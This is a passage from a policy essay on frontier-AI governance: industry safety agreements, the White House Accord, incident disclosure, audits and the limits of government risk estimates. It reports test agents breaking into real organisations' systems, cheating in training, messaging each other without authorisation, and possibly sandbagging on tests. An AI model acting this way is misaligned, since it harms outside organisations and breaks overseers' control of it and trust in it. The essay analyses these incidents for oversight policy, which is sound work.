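Amodei therefore asked the government to mediate such talks or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Six days after the essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim the companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers would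 get less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*.

The lawsuit may be weak, because Amodei only published an essay, and the three executives who publicly agreed with it haven't necessarily promised to do anything. But the suspicion behind the lawsuit has some basis. A slowdown would reduce the companies' spending and protect their lead over newcomers, and the French developer Mistral has accused some incumbents of using the moment to consolidate their position. A waiver broad enough to allow a real pause could also cover ordinary collusion, so Felstead wants a narrow one with conditions.

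He suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could explain which safety agreements they would accept, although private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. A cleaner solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop when their models reach certain dangerous abilities, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Either way, developers would need the government's help to restrain themselves together. They can restrain themselves individually without that help, but they lose the most to competitors when they act alone.

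### The White House Accord

Trump offered the companies something much lighter. On September 29, he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. They agreed to four layers of checks, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes:

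- internal controls that monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the repairs

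The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It contains no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, according to a commentary on Mondaq. It also sets no standards for auditors and doesn't require companies to publish the auditors' findings. The companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, so not all of them are new restraint.

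Wang and colleagues had concluded from the 2023 commitments that promises should be precise, suited to each company, and open to public checking. The Accord does poorly on all three. "Robust" controls could mean almost anything, and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same promises as OpenAI. The outside auditor is an improvement, but the public may never see the audit.

The companies have since made the Accord somewhat more precise. They met members of the administration's AI task force on December 3 and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to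 review compliance.

These dates make it possible to identify a company that does nothing. A company that misses them would be embarrassed and might worry about the FTC. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and a broken public promise could perhaps count as deceptive. But a company could meet every deadline and still race its competitors. The Accord doesn't limit how fast developers improve their models or require them to hold a model back while they fix problems an auditor has found. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, but Crowell & Moring warns that even these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

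## Who can see the risk

The White House Accord promises outside auditors, and the other proposals depend on regulators, insurers, courts or licensed verifiers. All of these parties need to know how dangerous a model is, or at least how carefully its developer has handled it, but the developer has most of that information.

### What only the developer knows

A developer knows what data and methods it used to train a model, and it can review what the model did during training. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI studied the training of the unreleased model that was mainly responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attempts to cheat, such as searching for hidden files, had become more common during one training run, and the training had then reinforced them. An outsider who tested the finished model might have noticed that it cheated, but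 not that the cheating had increased during training.

Failed tests can be just as revealing. OpenAI was giving its models a hacking test of 898 tasks, including 198 that none of them had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, and some began leaving each other messages on an internal system without authorisation. During the incident, 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 unsolved ones. Outsiders can learn from a published score how many tasks a model solved, but not what it tried when it couldn't solve one.

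Developers' internal use of AI is also mostly invisible to outsiders. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, with expanded permissions and no visibility for outside regulators. Outsiders rarely hear about near misses, either. On July 4, a week before the break-in, OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. The company did not describe the incident publicly until August.

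Developers have better reasons to keep quiet about security, since describing how they protect a model's weights could help a thief. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many such details should stay confidential and that most people couldn't interpret them. They therefore doubt that publishing more can alone close the gap between what developers and outsiders know. They also expect private information to become more important, partly because developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use and more capable models may deliberately do badly on tests.

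### What the gap costs everyone else

By the end of June 2026, test models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all broken into outside organisations' systems. The developers hadn't noticed yet, so no regulator could have known. An official writing rules that month would have had good reason to focus on the models customers use, and little reason to ask how developers seal off their tests.

An insurer would have made a similar mistake. Suppose it offered to cover break-ins by a developer's test agents, and each break-in cost $2 million on average. In early July it would have found none on the public record. If it guessed one break-in every five years, the fair premium would be $400,000 a year. But Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations in no more than four months. At that rate there would be at least nine break-ins a year, and the fair premium would be at least $18 million.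 Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have responded to this kind of ignorance by excluding AI harms altogether.

A court can order a developer to hand over documents, but only after a victim sues, and the victim first has to know about the harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Shavell's formula includes the chance of a lawsuit, which is zero for harm that nobody notices, however strict the law is. To prove OpenAI negligent, Hugging Face could point out that some OpenAI staff had seen agents getting onto the internet in late May, but it knows this because OpenAI published it.

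Customers can't compare developers either. In August, a hospital choosing between Anthropic and Google could have read about Anthropic's three break-ins but not Google's, which Google confirmed only in September. For about seven weeks, Anthropic looked worse than Google because it had been more open. Before Google's confirmation, it had been one of the only AI labs without a disclosed security lapse, as Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

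### Who knew what in 2026

The table gives the dates for four sets of break-ins, all by AI agents that the developers were testing.

| Who was affected | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the developer told those affected | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | From July 11 | July 20, after warning signs in late May | By July 21 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
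| Australia's Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24, from the prime minister |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | July 23–24 | July 27, though it couldn't reach one of them | July 30 |
| Three companies (Google) | May | End of July | By September 18 | September 18 |

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out a timeline from documents the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, but took another four weeks to email the agency that runs the Medicare web portal. That email came 84 days after the break-in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found no evidence that its agent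 had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He accepted that it should have passed on even partial information much sooner. He also agreed that the break-in might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

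Google took longer to disclose its breaches. It learned that its model had broken into three companies from Irregular, the security firm that ran the tests, and confirmed this only when the Wall Street Journal asked, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google had told the three companies and federal authorities. But Google saw no need to tell the public, because no harm had resulted and the model had stopped each time after identifying the systems as real.

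Google has a point about severity. One of Anthropic's models carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, which is clearly worse. But nobody outside Google could check its judgment while the incidents were secret. If developers announce only the break-ins that do damage, people will also underestimate how often models get out of their tests.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that no independent institution would have found the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents or required the companies to disclose them. Both want licensed verifiers, and Freedman runs Fathom, so they have a solution to promote. They seem right about Anthropic's break-ins. In the OpenAI incident, however, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its own systems and announced it five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

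### Developers were late to know too

In all four cases, the developer took longer to find out what had happened than it then took to warn the affected organisations. Anthropic, for example, took about three months to notice its earliest break-ins and then three days to start contacting the victims.

Some OpenAI employees knew things that others at the company needed to know. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet and exchanging messages without permission. After the outage in July, the leaders of the security response repaired the affected system, but they didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. OpenAI then resumed the tests, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company admitted some early signals could have triggered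 an earlier response.

OpenAI also didn't immediately connect its own problem with Hugging Face's. An alarm on July 19 led it to investigate its agents, and it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that they had obtained. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because someone had used them in the attack. That was how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

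The other discoveries followed from this one. Anthropic started looking through its records two days after OpenAI's announcement. On July 27 it told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular alerted Google at the end of the month. OpenAI found the Medicare incident during a wider review it started after the Hugging Face break-in. Without that break-in, some of these incidents might still be unknown.

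Looking for break-ins takes a lot of work. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing its records back to November 2025. By early October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review and had notified over 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

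### Incident reports and whistleblowers

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also give the office a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This gives the state some view of models that never reach customers.

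SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, however. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to injury or death. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the thresholds are the same as in the FRONTIER Act (50 people or $1 billion). Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased.

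SB 53 probably didn't require reports of most of the four break-ins. Nobody was hurt in any of them. The Hugging Face break-in might fall under the rule on deception, but a lawyer could dispute whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and whether the incident showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The rule fits Anthropic's and Google's cases even less well, because someone had left the internet connection open by mistake and the models had no barrier to get around.

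A broader definition would help, but only somewhat. If developers had to report every break-in to the victim and the public within 15 days of discovering it, OpenAI would have had until August 27 to report the Medicare incident, still 70 days after it happened. Google would have had to report in mid-August instead of September. The dates for Hugging Face and Anthropic wouldn't have changed, because both developers met that deadline.

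A deadline that runs from discovery could also discourage developers from searching their records, since a company that never searches will have nothing to report. Lawmakers could require developers to keep records of their agents' actions and search them regularly. That would be more expensive than a reporting duty alone, but it would address the delay before discovery, which a reporting duty doesn't cover.

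Reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. OpenAI sent its Medicare warning to a public tip inbox that staff checked once a day. They saw it almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A single office for such reports, like California's, would avoid some of these delays. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome this.

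SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to a manager, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports and give the employee monthly updates.

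This could work well when a company is hiding something that its safety staff understand. It offers less to an engineer in another department who stumbles on a problem. It also wouldn't have helped much at OpenAI in May, since there is no sign the team that noticed the agents' behavior foresaw a break-in.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, can look for risks before an incident occurs. Developers give it and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States access to some models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit the two bodies with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before releasing their models. This is good evidence that outsiders can find problems a developer has missed, even when the developer has been testing the same model for months.

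But developers cooperate with the institute voluntarily. No British law obliges them to hand over a model, so they can decide which models it sees, when, and with how much supporting information. Testing before release also wouldn't normally include reading records of training and internal tests, where the evidence of the 2026 break-ins was. The institute's tests can show what a model is able to do, but not what another model did in the developer's own systems three months earlier.

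Outside investigators came closer to having access to those records after the break-ins. In a July 29 update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research groups, to assess the models' behavior. Anthropic discussed a review with METR that would include access to all its transcripts. Both developers deserve some credit, but they invited the investigators only after they knew something had gone wrong.

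### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to have such access before an incident. Ball, Weil, Trout and Anderljung are among the paper's 48 authors, though they may not all endorse every claim in it. They disagree about licences, lawsuits and insurance, but can apparently work together on the case for outside audits.

A common mistake in testing is to judge a whole company by one part of it, for instance by checking a released model and concluding that the developer is careful. The paper calls this an abstraction error and proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which show how far an auditor has ruled out such errors and how much the auditor had to take on trust.

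| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents, usually for a few weeks | "We found no evidence that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack" | Abilities that are hard to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, hidden models |
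| 2, moderate | Samples of training and testing records, parts of the model's inner workings, past incidents and staff interviews, over months | The company's own tests gave the results it claims, and it followed its rules for this release | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment |
| 3, high | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring over several years | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
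| 4, very high | The same, plus the computer hardware, with surprise inspections and several independent audit teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

A level 1 auditor who examined one of OpenAI's public models in June would almost certainly have missed the agents' message board, because the audit wouldn't have covered internal research models. A level 2 auditor would have interviewed staff and asked about past incidents, so someone from the team that noticed the behavior in May might have mentioned it. But the auditor would have seen only samples of the records.

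Anthropic's figures illustrate how a random sample might miss rare break-ins. If an auditor had picked 1,000 of the 141,006 test runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six with a break-in would have been about 4%. With 10,000 runs it would have been 36%, and a 95% chance would have required about 55,000. A sensible auditor would search for signs of internet access instead, but would first have to suspect that the agents could get online, and Anthropic had told its models that they couldn't.

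Continuous monitoring at level 3 would have had a much better chance of detecting this kind of behavior. Even so, OpenAI improved its own monitoring for it with hindsight, which an auditor in May would have lacked despite having the records.

Audits would still help the parties that now have to guess. Insurers would get comparable information about different developers, and a hospital could rely on one shared assessment instead of testing every model itself. If something went wrong, the hospital could use the audit as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. But a model can change within days, so Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusion to lapse when the facts behind it no longer hold. They also want auditors to be independent of the companies they examine, and at level 3 someone other than the developer would have to pay the auditors.

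Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. These estimates look low next to OpenAI's review, which costs about as much each day as a whole level 1 audit. An auditor could save money by checking the developer's monitoring instead of repeating it, but would then have to trust more of what the developer provides.

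In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. They think governments may eventually need level 4 to check whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

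## Whether any central body can assess the risk

Audits, reporting duties and whistleblowers can reveal information that a frontier developer is hiding, such as a break-in or a failed test. But even full access to the developer's records wouldn't reveal the probability that its model will cause a catastrophe, because the developer doesn't know it either. A government agency would have to work out that probability itself, and many people who distrust central control doubt that it could.

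### Hayek's argument

Hayek (1945) made the classic case against central knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an essay about economic planning. He wrote that finding the best plan would be a matter of logic if one mind knew what everybody wanted and what resources existed, but nobody knows all this. Separate people have "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge", much of it about particular circumstances of time and place. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty.

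A planner could ask the shippers for reports, but to use them he would have to turn them into statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek therefore wanted to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". That man also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and he learns it from prices. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, although hardly any of them know why.

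Hayek made a partial exception for scientific knowledge. He accepted that well-chosen experts might have the best command of it, though somebody would still have to choose them. A regulator of frontier AI needs much of this kind of knowledge, such as how to tell whether a safeguard works, and the people who have it are concentrated in a few companies. An agency could station staff at all the leading developers, which no planner could have done with the world's shippers.

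Hayek's argument applies better to what happens after a model's release, when customers connect it to their own equipment. An engineer at a water company may know that the pumps and the alarm depend on the same AI agent, so one fault could disable both. The developer and the agency probably don't know this. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, imagine AI systems controlling the water supply that cools the data centers on which AI systems run. A single failure there could do much more damage than someone looking at only one part would expect.

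However, Hayek's remedy doesn't work for catastrophic risk. Unlike tin, the chance that a model will help cause a pandemic isn't bought or sold, so no price rises when that chance does. A company deciding whether to install another AI agent knows the agent's price but can't infer the danger to outsiders from it. Hayek's essay is a good reason to doubt central estimates of AI risk, but not to expect that companies deciding separately would do better.

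### How official estimates have fared

The record of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a fair test of what a central body can find out. One of AISI's measures is how long a human expert would need to do the cyber tasks that a model can complete. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and the UK government announced the figure for some cyber tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute had cut its estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. The institute said it couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

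Revisions like this matter a great deal to anyone planning defences. After two years, a starting length of 16 minutes grows to about two hours if the length doubles every eight months, but to about nine hours if it doubles every 4.7 months.

Part of the problem is that AISI has few long tasks. Only six in this set take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them. Such results show that a model is good at hacking but not how good. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length for them.

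AISI then spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing secret research. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), a model solved the test the first time AISI used it, and the speed of progress surprised the institute. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

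Even this result is hard to interpret, because the test could overstate the danger to a well-defended company in some ways and understate it in others. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. But a bigger budget or help from a human hacker might have made the models more dangerous, and AISI describes its results as a lower bound.

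METR has similar trouble with software tasks. It estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) expanded the collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR also doesn't know exactly how long people need for the tasks. In March, METR (2026) guessed that correcting for this might lower the figures for the best models by about 30%, but couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A model measured at ten hours might really be anywhere from four to ten.

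The kind of task matters even more. In notes on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reported that models manage tasks 40 to 100 times shorter when they operate a computer by looking at the screen. A regulator who wanted one number for a model's ability would have to decide which tasks to count.

Experts haven't agreed on a forecast. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published scenarios for AI up to 2030 that range from a plateau to faster progress. According to Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, the OECD gave them no probabilities and found too little evidence to rule any of them out. This seems honest, but it gives governments little help with practical decisions such as how many inspectors to hire.

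An agency could consult top experts and still misjudge AI progress, because individual experts can be confidently wrong. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, predicted that the problems in a test called FrontierMath would "resist AIs for several years at least". Kolt and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 then solved more than 25% of them, while earlier models had solved 2%.

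All these estimates cover only what models can do. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on who gets the models, what those people want and how well everyone else is defended. AISI says it can't tell from its figures how a model's abilities would work against defended systems in the real world. An agency with a perfect test of a model's hacking ability would still have to guess how many hackers will use the model for mass harm.

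### Why numbers in a law go out of date

As training methods improve, a fixed computing threshold misses more and more of the models it was meant to cover. Ball puts efficiency gains at about 400% a year. If that means the same result takes a fifth of the computing each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 4 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is below even the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

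A fixed threshold can also cover too many companies. Kolt and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and 2024. If a company's models use a tenth of the threshold and their training compute grows fourfold a year, the company would cross the threshold in about 20 months. Ball warns that smaller firms could become subject to rules they can't afford to follow, even though their models are far behind the frontier.

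Computing used after training also matters, because many models do better when they can work on a problem for longer. In AISI's tests on simulated networks, they were still improving at 100 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times what AISI allows in its shorter cyber tests. None of this computing counts toward a training threshold. Xavier concludes that rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete.

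Officials can change some of these numbers without a new law. Kolt and colleagues found provisions in the AI Act that allow this, but nothing that specifies what evidence should lead to a change. They don't necessarily consider this a flaw, because nobody can list every possible surprise in advance. The threshold's usefulness therefore depends on how well officials keep monitoring it.

The European Union had a related problem with its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants. The AI Act left much of the technical detail to European standards bodies, which were supposed to write standards before the duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The work fell behind, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The law granting the delay took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline, and postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to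 National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Many companies had lobbied for a delay, so the missing standards may not fully explain it. Still, hiring and lending are easier to study than catastrophes. Employers make millions of hiring decisions, and researchers can check them for errors and discrimination. If standards for these uses took longer than legislators expected, standards for preventing an AI catastrophe could easily take longer too.

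### One assessor or several

An agency that checks every developer can make the same mistake about all of them. Suppose five new models share a hidden flaw, and an assessor has a 20% chance of missing it. If one agency checks all five models with the same method, it has a 20% chance of approving all five. If each developer has a different assessor, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss the flaw is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

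| Who checks the five models | Chance that all five pass | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| One agency with one method | 20% | 20% |
| Five independent assessors who keep their findings private | 0.03% | 67% |
| Five independent assessors who warn each other before release | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Five assessors who all run the same test | 20% | 20% |

If one flawed model is enough to cause a catastrophe, five assessors who keep their findings private are much worse than a single agency, because each has its own chance of letting a flawed model through. The advantage of having several assessors comes from sharing findings, since once one discovers a flaw, the other four know what to look for.

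Assessors lose this advantage if they all run the same test, because they will miss the same things. Even a partial overlap in their methods greatly reduces it. If the methods share a blind spot that hides the flaw 10% of the time, then at least 10% of the time all of the assessors will miss it, even if there are a hundred of them.

The faulty router in Zero Energy is a small example. Any model AISI tested on that network could have used the same unintended shortcut, so testing more models there would not have corrected for it. Another institute that had built its own network would probably have made different mistakes.

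Estimates of progress have a similar weakness. AISI's figure of 4.7 months is close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's results on software tasks. A third group, Lyptus Research, found that AI's hacking ability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These similar results from different tasks are somewhat reassuring. But Lyptus used METR's method, and AISI also measures a task by how long it takes a human expert. If human time is a poor guide to what makes a task hard for AI, all three estimates could be wrong in the same way.

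AI assessors might make this worse. Kolt and colleagues expect that human evaluators won't keep up and that automated ones may become necessary, despite their shortcomings. They also note that models with similar designs can share a weakness. A country with ten licensed verifiers might effectively have only one if all ten used the same AI model for their checks.

Kolt had earlier recommended a portfolio of diverse and uncorrelated regulatory strategies, much as an investor spreads money across industries. Ball's competing certifiers could provide some of this variety, but a licensing authority could undo it by prescribing one test for all of them. It would have reason to, since insurers and customers need results they can compare. A sensible compromise might be to require every certifier to run a small set of common tests as well as its own.

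More assessors also raise more false alarms. If each one has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a flaw in a safe model, the chance that at least one of five will is about 23%. All five developers might then delay their releases to investigate a problem that doesn't exist. Such delays may be worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe, but they give developers a motive to ask for fewer assessors.

### What a central body can do better

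A central body can see patterns that no single company sees. Suppose a warning sign appears at each of five developers about once every five years. In any one year, a single developer has about an 18% chance of seeing it, while an agency that collects reports from all five has a 63% chance. A warning from one company can also help another, as when Anthropic's warning led to the discovery of Google's break-ins.

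Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) collects reports of cyberattacks from across the country. It received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may have come from victims getting better at recognising AI's involvement. But a hospital or bank that suffered one attack could not have noticed the increase. The British government plans to require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which should give the NCSC better figures.

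Governments can also draw on secret intelligence about hostile states. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) calls the warning unprecedented. The public can't inspect secret evidence, so it has to take some of this on trust. But a verifier who knew nothing about a hostile state's plans could badly underestimate how dangerous a model would be in that state's hands.

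AISI's errors are also easier to forgive because it published them. It disclosed its earlier estimate of an eight-month doubling time, why the newer figure is uncertain and how few long tasks it has. Before adding Mythos Preview, it also recalculated the doubling time leaving out one model at a time, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. An insurer has less reason to publish its mistakes, and a developer may lose customers by doing so.

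A public body can also tell a government that nobody knows how large the risk is. In November, AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but that it was "highly uncertain" about this. It added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This advice is useful even without a probability because it gives ministers a reason not to rely on those techniques.

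It is unclear whether other governments could build a body as good as AISI. Ball accepts that the British and American testing institutes have, by most accounts, hired capable people, but he worries more about money and old technology. He cites the US agency that enforces export controls on advanced chips, which he says has lacked funds and uses outdated computer systems despite support from both parties. An AI agency with the same problems could collect thousands of incident reports without the staff to read them.

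A central body seems better suited to collecting evidence and publishing estimates than to being the only judge of whether a model is safe. AISI can correct a mistaken doubling time within months, but if an agency wrongly approves a dangerous model and there is no other check, the correction may come too late.

### Acting without a reliable estimate

Kolt and colleagues draw on complexity theory, the study of systems with many interacting parts, such as power grids and financial markets. A small failure in these systems can spread and do enormous damage. They object that the AI Act defines systemic risk by effects that are actual or "reasonably foreseeable", because the worst effects of a complex system may be neither until it is too late. They make three proposals for governing AI under what they call deep uncertainty.

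The first is that governments should be able to act early and on a large scale. If thousands of traders use the same automated tool and it turns out to have a dangerous fault, an inspector who visits them one at a time won't finish before the damage is done. The regulator would need the staff, legal powers and technology to deal with all of them at once.

Their second proposal is to keep revising the rules in response to new information, as environmental agencies do when they manage a changing ecosystem. Xavier suggests reviewing the rules on a fixed schedule, such as every three or six months. He also wants governments to decide in advance how they will respond to certain events. For instance, an independent review could start automatically if a model passes a particular hacking test. His framework is meant to work whether progress slows, continues or speeds up, though he hasn't tested it.

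The third proposal is to accept weaker evidence when a harm could spread quickly. A regulator might tighten a safety standard after the interim results of a test instead of waiting for the final ones. Kolt and colleagues argue that the cost of delay can grow exponentially while the cost of a precaution grows only linearly. Suppose a fault affects 100 systems, the number doubles every day, and each system costs $1,000 to repair. Repairs would cost $100,000 at first and about $102 million ten days later. A precaution that costs $1 million a day would cost $10 million over the same period.

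This reasoning depends on the harm spreading that way. If the fault stayed in the first 100 systems, the regulator would have spent $10 million to avoid $100,000 of damage. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how closely an AI system is connected to other systems, because one that works in isolation probably can't start a chain of failures. They leave the details for specific industries to future work.

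It is easier for a regulator to find out what an AI system is connected to than how likely it is to cause harm. For example, a regulator can ask a water company whether an AI agent controls its pumps, but can't look up the chance that the agent will shut down the city's water supply. Much of the knowledge about these connections is scattered among engineers, as Hayek would have expected, so the regulator would have to ask them regularly and give them a reason to answer.

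The experience of AISI and METR shows that automatic triggers can fail when tests can't keep up with models. If a government promised to act once models could complete 24-hour software tasks, METR couldn't reliably tell with its present tests when that had happened, so models might pass the limit without triggering action. A better rule would also require action when models become too capable for the available tests to measure, since that is when officials know least about what the models can do.

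## Whether to make rules before the evidence is in

If officials act when models become too capable for the available tests to measure, they must rely on weak evidence, but if they wait for better evidence, companies and customers may already depend on the technology. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, and people now call it the Collingridge dilemma. A government can easily change the course of a new technology, but by the time it knows what harm the technology does, changing course is slow and expensive.

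A column in Business and Finance describes how Thomas Midgley invented both a lead additive that made car engines run better and the refrigerant Freon. The additive caused lead poisoning, and Freon released chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Governments eventually banned both. An early ban on Freon would have cost much less, but nobody had a reason to propose one at the time.

Early rules can also go wrong. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act. Congress passed it in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Governments, they add, find it hard to change course once they have chosen a way to regulate something, so a bad rule can be as hard to undo as a bad technology.

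Governments can sometimes control a risk after the damage has begun. The ozone layer started to recover after they agreed to limit the chemicals depleting it, because the damage had built up slowly enough for them to respond. Kolt and colleagues compare AI to a pandemic instead. Lockdowns and border closures work best before a virus has spread, when officials know least about it, so the case for strong measures can weaken as the evidence improves.

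### Two models with opposite advice

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster but might turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries wouldn't be able to switch back after a disaster. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but every quiet year makes it seem less likely. Let μ be the believed chance that a disaster will ever happen, and λ the yearly rate at which it would strike if one is coming. During quiet years, μ falls at the rate

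λμ(1 − μ)

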